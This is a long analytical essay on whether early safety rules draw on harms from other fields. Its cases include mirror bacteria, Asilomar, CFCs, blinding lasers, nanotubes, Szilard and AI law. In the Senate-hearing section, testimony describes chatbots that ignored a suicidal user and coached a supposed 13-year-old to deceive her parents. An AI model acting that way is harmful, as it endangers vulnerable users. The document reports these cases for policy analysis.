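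The biologists at Asilomar faced similar ignorance in 1975 and resumed work with disabled bacteria. Adamala and colleagues reject that solution for mirror bacteria. Bacteria that need a synthetic nutrient could lose that need through evolution or human error, and even high-containment laboratories have accidents. Anyone who had a disabled mirror bacterium could also remove its safeguards fairly easily. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but they could not protect the whole environment. The group wants researchers to stop before making either a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. It recommends no new limits on mirror molecules for other purposes, since the molecules could be used in long-lasting drugs.

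### Restraint since the 2024 warning

Scientists first warned against mirror organisms in 1992, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), but the warning did not deter funders. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million to two universities to "design, construct, and safely deploy" mirror cells. The European Union and China funded related projects.

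After the 2024 article, official bodies soon took up the discussion. The UK government's *Mirror life* records that experts at a government meeting in January 2025 wanted a clear distinction between mirror molecules and anything that can reproduce itself, so that rules would not obstruct useful research. A press release, *Mirror Bacteria Report Call for a Global Discussion About Possible Risks* (2024), had announced further events for 2025 in France, Britain and Singapore. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, an international group of experts, asked the US National Academies for a workshop, which led to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).

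Experts still disagree about where research should stop. WHO's *Q&A on Mirror Biology and Mirror Life* (2026) notes that some scientists would prohibit mirror ribosomes, mirror-image versions of the machines that assemble a cell's proteins. That would stop research earlier than a ban on making a full set of mirror proteins. A mirror ribosome could make mirror proteins for research, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror cell. In late 2025 the Dialogues Fund warned that other kinds of research might inadvertently help someone create mirror life.

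In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the secretary-general, called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, has formed an international working group on mirror-life policy. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* recommends that the United States work with China in particular, and argues that secrecy would be impractical and destabilising.

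These bodies can advise but not prohibit. In June 2026, scientists were still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions (Cara, 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*). Ireland reported the next month that no research group was known to be trying to make a mirror organism, which experts estimated would take another 10 to 30 years. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported on research that might make mirror life detectable, a kind of preparation Adamala and colleagues had suggested.

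### How much the mirror argument borrows

The *Science* article mentions neither pandemics nor people with weak immune systems. It does compare mirror bacteria to "an invasive species with few natural predators", and its remarks on containment rely on past laboratory accidents. The comparison helps readers picture the danger, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because the group had already explained why predators and viruses would fail. The laboratory accidents matter more because they are the reason for doubting that containment would work, and they come from the same history of infections that shaped the genetic engineering rules.

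The argument against mirror bacteria also draws on past infections for a step that seems obvious. Adamala and colleagues reason that bacteria growing unchecked in a person's tissues would do harm and might kill, as doctors know from infections with ordinary bacteria, especially in patients whose defences have failed. *The Inverted Bacteria That Experts Think Might Kill Everyone*, a popular version of the argument by Bentham's Bulldog, relies more openly on immune deficiency and begins with an invented plague from a series of science fiction novels.

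Past disease therefore shows how bad an infection could be, but the reason to expect infections from mirror bacteria comes from chemistry. This part of the argument relies least on earlier harm, and nobody has tested it on a living mirror cell.

### A weapon of little value and an organism nobody needs

Mirror bacteria are a clearer case of limits coming before harm than any earlier one, because they do not exist and so cannot have caused undetected harm. A factory, by contrast, can release a dangerous gas for forty years before anyone notices. The protocol on blinding laser weapons came at a slightly later stage, after prototypes, accidents and possibly some deliberate blinding.

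Governments made the laser ban legally binding, while the restraint on mirror bacteria is mostly voluntary. Adamala and colleagues cited the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a set of principles for scientists' conduct, as one inspiration for how to proceed. The limits they proposed on mirror genomes and proteins had to be new because no older field had reason to restrict them.

Restraint was also easier in both cases because people had little to lose. The officers whom Perry consulted saw limited use for blinding lasers. Adamala and colleagues argue that chemists can make useful mirror molecules without mirror bacteria, and the WHO sees few benefits in mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition. Unlike the controls on CFCs, neither restraint has been tested against a large industry or an army that depended on the technology.

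The mirror biologists probably made more difference than the timing alone suggests. Funders were still supporting mirror-cell research 27 years after the first warning, so general unease had not been enough to stop it. But the technical obstacles were so large that the grants might have produced nothing dangerous for decades, and it is too early to say whether researchers will still follow the 2024 appeal once the work becomes easier. The protocol on blinding lasers could survive an occasional violation because a laser can injure only people within its range. A mirror bacterium might spread around the world after a single escape, so every laboratory able to make one would have to observe a voluntary limit.

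## Whether early safety rules usually borrow harm from elsewhere

Most early safety rules relied more on earlier harms than the appeal against mirror bacteria did. The table compares the cases on the four tests.

| Rule | What came first | What its makers cited | Where its content came from | Whether it would have come anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law, 1962 | Direct harm, some of it undetected | Years of hearings, then thalidomide | An older bill, plus stricter rules on trials | A weaker law, probably |
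| Reactor design review, from 1947 | No known reactor harm | Accidents worked out on paper | A new method, with radiation limits based on X-ray and radium injuries | Doubtful without the bomb programme |
| Reactor siting rule, 1962 | Direct harm at Windscale and SL-1 | The need to explain how the agency judged sites | Earlier reviews and drafts, a dose figure for radiation workers | Almost certainly |
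| Genetic engineering guidelines, 1976 | No known harm from recombinant organisms | Ignorance of the hazards | Containment levels from germ and tumour-virus laboratories, new rules on weakened bacteria | Tighter containment, probably; the pause, much less likely |
| US ban on CFC aerosols, 1978 | Perhaps some undetected ozone loss | A forecast of ozone loss and extra skin cancers | A new split between essential and other uses, under laws on dangerous products | Much of the change, yes |
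| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | An ozone hole of disputed cause | Forecasts of worldwide ozone loss | Largely trade negotiation | Some agreement, probably |
| European halt to GM crop approvals, 1998 to 2004 | No known harm from GM food, but deaths from BSE | Gaps in labelling and tracing | An approval system dating from 1990 | Less likely without BSE and the French blood scandal |
| Blinding laser protocol, 1995 | Accidents, and possibly some deliberate blinding | Wounds from older weapons | A declaration of 1868, a Pentagon policy, a medical definition of blindness | Doubtful without the campaign |
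| Appeal against mirror bacteria, 2024 | No direct harm possible | Chemistry and immune experiments | New limits on mirror genomes and proteins | Doubtful |

In six of the nine cases, all but the drug law, the siting rule and the laser protocol, nobody had yet shown that the regulated activity had injured anyone. This gives some support to the popular claim that the rules came before harm. But in every case except the drug law, where the harm came from the drugs themselves, people relied at least partly on injuries from a different activity.

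### What an earlier harm supplies

Rule-makers can borrow a reason to act, a measure of the danger, or a ready-made standard or institution from an older field, and they may borrow one without the others.

Earlier harm was clearly a *reason to act* on GM food, because mad cow disease had left people distrustful, and on blinding lasers, because campaigners pointed to gas victims. Earlier harm also gave the Manhattan Project's health officials a reason to act, but they were protecting workers from daily exposure, not reviewing reactors for accidents. Berg's group, the chemists who warned about CFCs and the mirror biologists each started from a mechanism they thought would do damage.

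A *measure of the danger* was much more common. Reactor reviewers could use radiation injuries, and in the CFC case there were cancers from ordinary sunlight. The NIH committee used older diseases in the same way, and the opponents of blinding lasers used war wounds. The GM dispute had no such measure, so neither side could point to a record of injuries when arguing over how strict the rules should be, which may be one reason the argument lasted so long.

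A *ready-made standard or institution* saves time, as it did for the NIH after Asilomar. Institutions save time after a disaster too. Within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident, governments had agreed on two treaties, covering warning and assistance, which the International Atomic Energy Agency was already equipped to draft. An institution can also come from a field with no history of injuries, as the Montreal Protocol's trade rules did. A borrowed standard may fit badly, as the eye-chart test in the laser protocol did.

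Biologists are still borrowing in this way. At a 2025 meeting marking fifty years since Asilomar, working groups discussed "environmental safety levels" for synthetic organisms deliberately released into soil or water. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes these as a parallel to laboratory biosafety levels. Researchers who write about AI safety rules draw on nuclear power, civil aviation, medicines and finance, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025).

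People writing early safety rules have usually used harm from elsewhere to judge how bad a danger might be and what to do about it, but that harm has less often been their reason for starting.

### Two wider searches

Nine cases are a small sample, and writers on the subject picked most of them because they were famous. Two researchers have looked beyond these cases.

AI Impacts, in its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), looked for efforts to head off a severe and complex problem decades ahead, without wide scientific concern, experience of similar problems, or feedback on whether the effort was working. It wanted to know whether anyone had succeeded under the conditions that people preparing for advanced AI seem to face. Its staff gathered 20 leads by searching the internet, asking friends and colleagues, and offering a bounty. One researcher, Rick Korzekwa, spent about 30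 minutes on each and rated it from 0 to 10 on seven criteria. He combined the ratings in a weighted average:

score = (20 × years in advance + 10 × lack of feedback + 5 × complexity of the prediction + 3 × novelty + 2 × severity + 2 × lack of scientific concern + 2 × specificity of the solution) ÷ 44

The rating for years in advance came from a formula that gave 2.75 to an action taken at the last moment, 7.1 to one taken ten years ahead and 9.6 to one taken twenty years ahead.

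Korzekwa found no clear example of what he was looking for, though he thought six leads might qualify on closer study. He could score only 19 of the 20 leads, and their mean score was 5.6. The effort against antibiotic resistance, which Alexander Fleming had warned about in his 1945 Nobel lecture, scored highest of the leads at 7.11. The two comparison cases, which Katja Grace had already studied in depth, were the Asilomar conference, which scored 5.70, and Leo Szilard's attempts to control the atomic bomb, which scored 7.24.

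The leads scored lowest on lack of feedback, averaging 3.8, with none above 7. Even people who seemed to be preparing without feedback had something to learn from. Those who planned for a storm like Hurricane Katrina had earlier hurricanes to go by, and the Swiss, who built mountain fortifications against invasion, had watched other countries fight. This supports the idea that early precautions usually draw on someone's past experience.

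The AI Impacts ratings give weaker support than the headline result suggests for the view that early safety rules usually borrow harm from elsewhere. The criterion closest to borrowing is novelty, which measured whether people could reuse the solution to a past threat, and it had only 3 of the 44 points of weight. Earliness and lack of feedback together had 30. AI Impacts reports that novelty lowered the average lead's score by 0.30 points, which, given the small weight, implies a rating of only about 5.6 out of 10. A case could also score badly for reasons unrelated to borrowing, such as people acting three years ahead instead of twenty.

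The ratings are rough too. Korzekwa gave each case a low and a high estimate, and the high one was on average 80 per cent above the low one. More than half the leads had a high estimate above Szilard's score, so some might score higher than his case after a few days' work. Several leads were problems, such as the year 2000 computer bug, for which he did not always identify who had acted or when.

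In the other search, *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Loke studied when private actors such as scientists and companies agree to limit a dangerous technology with little help from government. He also began with 20 leads, spent an hour or two on each, and kept six. Szilard's secrecy campaign and Asilomar were the most successful. Most of the others came from biology, including attempts by journals to hold back dangerous papers and an agreement among DNA synthesis companies to screen their customers.

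Loke found that in each successful case, an event had made the danger look plausible. War was coming when Szilard appealed to his colleagues. Berg's experiments alarmed biologists before Asilomar. The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed made American officials and scientists worry about bioterrorism. Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, had few such events, and the effort to govern it failed.

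Loke's list is much better evidence that people need to be frightened by something than that they need an actual harm. Berg's experiments had hurt nobody, and Pollack was alarmed by a plan. Of the events on the list, the attacks of 2001 best fit "borrowed harm". Loke also names other conditions that came with success, including a small field, the threat of government regulation, and the backing of journals and eminent scientists, but he says he cannot tell from six cases how much each one mattered.

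Loke suggested that people worried about the long-term dangers of AI should connect them with present concerns such as data privacy. A reader replied that the study showed only that a danger must seem real and prominent, and that people might achieve this by arguing about the extreme danger directly. The reader added that atomic bombs and engineered germs are violent and dramatic, so if anything these cases count against dwelling on milder harms. The reader is right about the evidence, since none of the six efforts began with people extrapolating from a small everyday harm to a catastrophic one.

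### When a forerunner counts

Microbes have always caused disease, and machines have always killed people. If that is enough to call the mirror-life appeal or the reactor review "borrowed", then every early rule counts as borrowed, and no case could disprove the claim that early rules borrow harm.

A safety rule should count as borrowing harm from elsewhere only if its makers cited the earlier harm when arguing for it, or if a number, clause or procedure in its text came from a document written in response to that harm. The harm should also be specific enough that leaving it out would change the argument or the text. The cancers of the radium dial painters are specific enough, but the general idea that technologies can be dangerous is not.

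On this condition, several important provisions borrowed nothing:

- Teller's method of imagining a worse accident than the designers had
- the numerical survival limit for weakened bacteria
- the Montreal Protocol's formula for consumption
- the request that biologists stop short of a full mirror genome

A rule would count against the general claim if its makers cited no earlier injury and set every limit from scratch. None of the nine meets both conditions. The mirror-life appeal comes closest, but it still relies on past laboratory accidents to argue that containment would fail.

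Looking for traces can miss influences that left none, and the ozone hole may have influenced the Montreal talks in this way. So the count of borrowings is probably too low, especially for reasons to act, which people may not write down.

### Whether the earlier harm caused anything

A reference to earlier harm in the history of a safety rule doesn't prove that the harm led to the rule, because campaigners often choose their examples after they have made up their minds. The Red Cross brochure about gas victims came out eight years after Sweden and Switzerland first raised the question of lasers, so it cannot have started the effort, though it may have helped win people over. Kennedy wanted a drug bill before he mentioned thalidomide. The deaths at SL-1 came before the siting rule but changed little in it.

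Dates and drafts can often show whether harm elsewhere led to a rule. If a proposal already existed in much the same form before the harm, the harm did not produce its content. The causal claim is easier to defend for a borrowed standard, since somebody had to copy the 20/200 limit from somewhere. A borrowed reason needs more evidence, ideally that the same people were unwilling to act before they learned of the harm. Few of the cases have such evidence. The case of European shoppers may come closest, but the surveys only partly support the link.

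Selection is the more serious problem. People remember Asilomar and Montreal because rules followed, and a historian who starts from a rule and looks backwards will nearly always find an earlier injury in a related activity. To learn whether such injuries make rules more likely, a historian has to start from the injuries and look for related activities that nobody regulated. For example, the dial painters' illnesses did not lead to protection for American uranium miners.

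### Carbon nanotubes after asbestos

Asbestos is about as strong a warning as any industry could have. Exposure to it at work still kills more than 200,000 people a year through lung cancer, lung scarring, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs. Doctors had documented the danger by the 1930s, but binding exposure limits came only about four decades later.

Carbon nanotubes are tubes of carbon atoms, with one or more walls, that manufacturers use in batteries, electronics and light, strong materials. Many are long, thin, stiff and slow to break down, the same properties that make asbestos fibres dangerous. In *Carbon nanotubes introduced into the abdominal cavity of mice show asbestos-like pathogenicity*, Poland, Duffin, Kinloch and colleagues (2008) tested this comparison by exposing the lining of the abdominal cavity in mice, a stand-in for the lining of the chest, to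 multi-walled nanotubes. Long ones caused inflammation and small clumps of immune cells called granulomas, as asbestos does, and the effect depended on length. Poland and colleagues also pointed out how much research groups and companies were investing in the material.

Regulators responded slowly. In 2013 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which cannot enforce the limits it recommends, advised that the air workers breathe contain no more than one microgram of nanotubes per cubic metre, averaged over eight hours, according to the review article *Carbon Nanotubes*. The World Health Organization's cancer agency later rated one widely used type, MWCNT-7, as possibly carcinogenic to humans. In June 2020 two campaign groups asked Massachusetts to add nanotubes to its list of toxic substances, so that companies would have to report using them. More than five years later,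 the state Toxics Use Reduction Institute's *Carbon Nanotube and Carbon Nanofiber Policy Analysis* (2026) supported the listing, but it was still a draft awaiting a council's vote. The state institute had found only eight companies in Massachusetts likely to be using the materials and subject to the law.

The European Union has gone further. From 1 May 2026 it classifies some multi-walled tubes as a category 1B carcinogen, meaning officials presume they cause cancer in people, according to the Nanotechnology Industries Association (NIA). The classification covers only tubes that are at least 5 micrometres long, between 30 nanometres and 3 micrometres wide, and more than three times as long as they are wide. Hygienists have long used much the same minimum length, maximum width and proportions to count asbestos fibres in air. The European Commission has also consulted on restricting such materials.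 The NIA accepts the classification but wants any restriction to be based on realistic exposure, since a fibre can do this damage only if someone breathes it deep into the lungs.

Asbestos therefore gave people a measure and some standards for nanotubes. A Dutch government institute has proposed a workplace limit of 0.01 fibres per cubic centimetre for stiff, durable nanofibres, because nobody can rule out asbestos-like effects. But in the eighteen years after the mouse study, the comparison did not produce the kind of quick and binding action that followed the deaths from vinyl chloride. In that case the American agencies were dealing with the same chemical that had killed factory workers, whereas nanotubes only resemble asbestos.

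The slow response is not a proven failure. *Physicochemical characterization and genotoxicity of the broad class of carbon nanotubes*, a study of materials from American factories, reports that the average worker handling them had just under ten years of exposure. Diseases from other fibres take longer than that to appear. Studies of workers had found signs of inflammation and other changes, but these were generally mild and inconsistent between studies. If cancers appear, nanotubes will be a case of undetected harm that regulators had been warned to expect, but otherwise officials will have been right not to treat every fibre like asbestos.

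The nanotube case also makes the celebrated successes look less typical. Nanotubes were a useful product with no known victims, and their resemblance to a terrible earlier harm was not enough to bring quick rules.

### Szilard and the chain reaction

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, foresaw the atomic bomb when there was no similar weapon to learn from. In 1934, eleven years before the first bomb, he patented the nuclear chain reaction. He warned the British authorities that it might lead to explosives "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". The War Office declined to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in 1936 (AI Impacts, *Examples of early action on risks*).

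Szilard's patent is less impressive than it sounds. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that Szilard had assumed a reaction nobody had found, and had the wrong kind of reaction in mind. Fission, the splitting of uranium, was not discovered until the winter of 1938 to 1939. The legal device was also old, since a British act of 1907 already let inventors assign weapons patents to the Crown and keep them secret. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's study of Szilard, finds it unclear whether he wanted to hide the idea or to interest the military, and concludes that the patent did neither.

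Szilard's 1939 campaign to keep fission research secret is a better test. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs it from letters, cables and interviews. When Szilard heard about fission in January, he saw that a chain reaction would be possible if each split atom released more than one neutron. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be conservative. For Fermi that meant playing down an unlikely possibility, but for Szilard, as he recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, it meant assuming the reaction would happen and taking precautions.

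On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that a chain reaction might lead to bombs, which would be especially dangerous in the hands of certain governments. By the middle of March his group and Fermi's had each detected the neutrons such a reaction would need. On 15 March German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. The physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the next day, but Szilard and Edward Teller then persuaded Fermi to accept a majority decision to delay publication, and he asked the journal to hold off printing.

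Under the plan, physicists would still send papers to journals to fix the date of each discovery, but the journals would withhold them from publication. The physicists would share their manuscripts with cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. British and American physicists agreed, but Joliot's team did not, because they believed in open science, feared that rivals would publish first, and had seen a news report suggesting that the secret was already out. As far as they knew, the scheme came only from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). That paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

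Szilard's case doesn't fit the borrowed-harm pattern very well. He worked out the danger from physics, and his letter to Joliot mentions no earlier disaster. The best case for borrowing is that he compared the bomb with ordinary explosives, and that he and his friends had personal knowledge of the government they feared. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian who helped to draft the cable to Paris, remembered being "very much afraid of the Nazis". But that is a fear of who would use a weapon, and counting it as harm from a neighbouring activity would stretch the claim until it was empty.

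His colleagues' change of mind fits the pattern more easily. After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany voluntarily stopped publishing on fission. In the United States, publication went on almost freely until the middle of 1940. Then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used a committee of the National Research Council to screen papers for the journals, without government involvement. By then the German army was overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure.

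The war was one of several differences between 1939 and 1940. Breit wrote to editors as a member of the National Academy of Sciences, while Szilard had no job and little standing. The French had already stopped publishing, so no foreign laboratory could wreck Breit's scheme as Joliot had wrecked Szilard's. Szilard's campaign had also got physicists used to thinking about secrecy, and Wellerstein considers this Szilard's most important contribution.

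The secrecy may have mattered. In 1940 Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and Fermi reluctantly kept the result to himself. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks publication might have changed the course of the war. According to MIRI's more cautious summary, Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, but this may have made little difference because the Germans were far behind for other reasons.

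Szilard's case shows that one person can recognise a new danger and design a workable rule for it without an earlier injury as evidence. He came close to getting that rule adopted in the spring of 1939, when Europe was still at peace. So an early safety rule does not strictly need a similar harm elsewhere. But the people who could have made his first plan work did not share his confidence in the prediction, and most of them accepted the restrictions only after their countries were at war.

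## Social media, biased software and unsafe products as the harms behind AI law

Szilard had to argue from physics, because nobody had built anything like an atomic bomb. Politicians who wanted to regulate everyday uses of AI could point to past experience. Government software had already accused innocent people of fraud, and many legislators believed they had failed to act while social media companies hurt children. The EU based its AI law mainly on worries about discrimination and on its existing rules for dangerous products, while American politicians talked mainly about social media.

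### Rules made for toys and machines

The EU adopted its AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), in June 2024. The law sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, sets strict conditions for those it classes as high-risk, requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and leaves most other software alone. During the negotiations, legislators also added duties for general-purpose models, including publishing a summary of the training data and, for the most powerful models, assessing wider risks.

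The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the first draft, describes two kinds of high-risk AI. The first is AI that serves as a safety component of a product, such as a machine or a medical device, that an outside body must already inspect. The second is AI whose use officials judge dangerous enough to health, safety or fundamental rights, such as choosing job applicants. To identify these uses, the Commission's staff started from an international list of 132 uses of AI and applied ten criteria, including how serious the harm could be, whether people could avoid the system, whether anyone could reverse the outcome, and whether the system had already caused harm or serious concern.

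Before selling a high-risk system, its maker has to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the legal requirements. Under the Commission's plan, independent bodies would assess AI inside regulated products, while most other makers would assess their own systems and register them in an EU database. The EU already used conformity assessments for toys, radio equipment and electrical appliances. Under a method that dates from 1985, European laws set general safety requirements and leave the technical detail to standards bodies. By 2021, the 2008 version of that method covered more than 20 sectors.

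Whether this counts as a borrowed standard depends on why the older rules existed. Some followed injuries, as when the EU tightened its medical device law in 2017 after a French company sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone. But the 1985 method was also meant to let goods cross borders without a separate inspection in each country. The AI Act's procedures therefore come from trade policy as well as from accidents, much like the consumption formula in the Montreal Protocol.

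Conformity assessment fits AI awkwardly because, as the European Commission recognised in 2021, it suits products that stay the same after sale, whereas some AI systems change considerably once people are using them. Unlike the NIH after Asilomar, the EU had also borrowed a procedure for enforcing standards before it had the standards. An inspector can measure whether a toy has parts small enough to choke a child, but there was no agreed test of whether a recruitment program treats applicants fairly. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national inspection arrangements among the reasons.

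### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax office began using a "risk classification" system to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the system treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents and demanded years of payments back, often over small errors in their paperwork. The government resigned over this in January 2021. A parliamentary inquiry found that algorithms had played a key part, according to DutchNews.nl (2024), and the national data protection authority called the tax office's approach "unlawful, discriminatory and contrary to privacy legislation". In December 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million for its handling of data on applicants' dual nationality.

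The Commission published its draft AI law three months after the resignation, but work on it appears to have started earlier. EU leaders had called for urgent attention to AI in 2017, an expert group began work in 2018, and the Commission set out its options in February 2020. Its discussion of welfare software also uses a different Dutch example, SyRI, a system that combined personal data from several agencies to find people likely to abuse the welfare state. A court in The Hague ruled against SyRI in 2020, finding that it was not transparent and interfered unduly with private life. Writers still confuse the two cases. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) attributes the government's resignation to SyRI, although the childcare scandal caused it.

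The impact assessment describes other harms that had already happened. The British Home Office had stopped using a program that sorted visa applicants, after allegations that it discriminated by nationality. Another British system, which analysed voices to catch people cheating in English tests, had reportedly led to the wrongful deportation of up to 7,000 people. A Finnish tribunal had prohibited a lender from using certain statistical methods to decide who got credit. Even so, the European Commission described robust and representative evidence of harm from AI as "scarce", because there was little data and no system for monitoring such harm. In the Commission's consultation, however, 89 per cent of respondents called discrimination by AI an important or very important concern.

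These cases count as direct harm if the regulated activity is using software to judge people, and the Commission's definition of AI was broad enough to include most such software. The Commission noted that most AI systems in use still followed rules that programmers had written, rather than learning from data. If the definition had covered only programs that learn, some of these cases would be borrowed harm from older kinds of government computing.

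The childcare scandal had a clearer influence on the negotiations that followed. *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe over risks of using algorithms*, a news article from that period, quotes Renske Leijten, a Dutch member of parliament. She complained that the draft gave people more guarantees against companies than against the state, although the government was the culprit in the childcare case. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who was helping to negotiate the law in the European Parliament, wanted published assessments of how high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights. The final Act requires public bodies, and some companies, to carry out such an assessment before using most high-risk systems.

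The scandal thus helped to correct a weakness in the procedure borrowed from product safety law, which focuses on manufacturers because a badly made toaster is dangerous in any kitchen. A fraud-detection program, however, may do little damage in one office and ruin families in another, depending on how officials use its results.

An honest assessment in 2013 might have exposed the use of nationality. It would have done much less about the demands for repayment, since a clerk with a paper file would have applied the same harsh rules. Amnesty International traces those rules to political campaigns against benefit fraud in the 1980s and 1990s, long before the risk system existed. An AI law could therefore have dealt with only part of the scandal its supporters cited.

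Human Rights Watch argued that the draft did too little to protect people who depend on social security. Campaign groups had asked the Commission to ban AI from the allocation of benefits. The Commission considered a ban but rejected it, arguing that well-supervised software could help officials direct scarce money and might even reduce discrimination by human staff. The Dutch data protection authority, however, complained in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed" since the inquiry, and criticised the student grants agency for using a discriminatory algorithm to look for fraud.

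### Social scoring

The Act also bans social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour in many parts of life and then treating them badly in unrelated ones. The European Commission compared the practice to the social credit system the Chinese government planned in 2014. It also cited SyRI and a system in the Danish municipality of Gladsaxe, and noted that more than 60 campaign groups had asked for a ban. The first draft covered only public authorities, but the final law applies to companies too. The official reasons in *Recital 31* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) concern discrimination, exclusion, dignity and equality, and mention no country.

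The comparison with China is questionable. Several specialists, including Vincent Brussee, then a researcher at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, say that China has no single national score for its citizens. Much of the system consists of blacklists and records of whether companies obey the law. If the specialists are right, Europeans partly based their ban on a misunderstanding.

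The mistake probably did little harm, since few European authorities wanted to rate citizens in general. The ban's wording could also cover a welfare office that penalised people using unrelated data. But a critic can fairly object that the ban made a spectacular foreign practice look like the main danger. The Act still conditionally allows many narrower scoring systems for detecting fraud, and a system of that kind had hurt the Dutch parents.

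### What senators said about social media

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a US Senate subcommittee held the first in a series of hearings on rules for AI. In the official record, *Oversight of A.I* (U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), chair Richard Blumenthal said that Congress had faced the same choice over social media and had "failed to seize that moment". He said the result was predators on the internet and toxic content that endangered children, and that Congress now had to act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real".

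Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, cited as a mistake Section 230, a 1996 provision that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. He recalled that the government had wanted to give a new industry breathing space, and listed child exploitation, cyberbullying and online drug sales among the consequences. When he said he was not sure he was happy with the outcome, Sam Altman answered, "Me, either." Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, told the senators, "We acted too slowly with social media."

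The speakers used social media as a reason to act quickly, but took most of their ideas for rules from other fields. Blumenthal proposed "nutrition labels" for AI models, and Marcus wanted independent scientists to evaluate models before release, somewhat like a clinical trial. The proposal to hold AI companies liable for harm came most directly from social media, since it would avoid another Section 230. This lesson also transfers best to AI, because a chatbot's words come from the company's own product, while a platform mostly carries what other people have written.

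Blumenthal hoped to act before the risks became real, but he had just listed harms that he said people had already seen, including housing discrimination, harassment of women and fraud with cloned voices. At the same hearing, Marcus described a chatbot that seemed to have played a part in a user's suicide and had never referred the person to human help. He said another had advised a person posing as a 13-year-old girl on how to deceive her parents so that she could travel with a 31-year-old man.

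Senator Richard Blumenthal used the comparison again at later hearings. His office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence* quotes him that July as saying the mistake over social media had been "to delay and disregard the danger". In his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, he warned that AI would be even harder to contain once it was released. In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general wrote to the leading AI companies about harm to children from chatbots, and said social media had hurt children partly because government watchdogs had not acted fast enough.

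#### How strong the comparison is

The argument assumes that social media caused serious damage and that earlier rules would have prevented it. Researchers dispute the most familiar charge behind the first assumption, that social media has made a generation of teenagers unhappy. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in his 2024 book *The Anxious Generation* that smartphones and social media had driven a sharp rise in teenage depression and anxiety. The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in *Nature* that researchers had looked for large effects and found a mix of small effects, inconsistent effects and none at all. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and calculated that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being.

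An average like this can hide severe harm to a minority. The harms on Durbin's list also do not depend on averages, because child exploitation and drug sales have identifiable victims. The second assumption is more doubtful, because the senators did not say which rule, in which year, would have prevented these crimes, or what else it would have prevented.

Kulothungan, Mohan and Gupta (2025), in *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. They credit light regulation in the 1990s, including Section 230, with helping the internet grow quickly, although they accept that problems such as fraud later needed targeted rules. For AI, they recommend rules focused on demonstrable harms. Their broad survey does not estimate how much stricter rules would have slowed growth. Neither side has shown what would have happened if Congress had acted sooner.

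### California's lessons from the internet, tobacco and oil

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from AI and asked three scholars for advice on what to do instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) followed in June 2025 and uses history more systematically than the senators had. It argues that policy makers need not wait until they have observed a harm, and that simulations, stress tests and comparisons with earlier industries can also count as evidence.

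| Earlier case | What happened | What the comparison supports |
|---|---|---|
| Early internet | Designers built networks for a small, trusted community, and the security flaws lasted after the public joined | Acting early, while people can still change the design |
| Tobacco | Companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while they publicly encouraged doubt | Making companies disclose what they know |
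| Fossil fuels | Energy companies forecast global warming accurately but stressed uncertainty in public | Independent checks, and the use of forecasts as evidence |

There were early warnings in the internet case. A 1976 journal article documented 339 computer-related crimes from one year, with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a program that he meant only to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses in the network remained.

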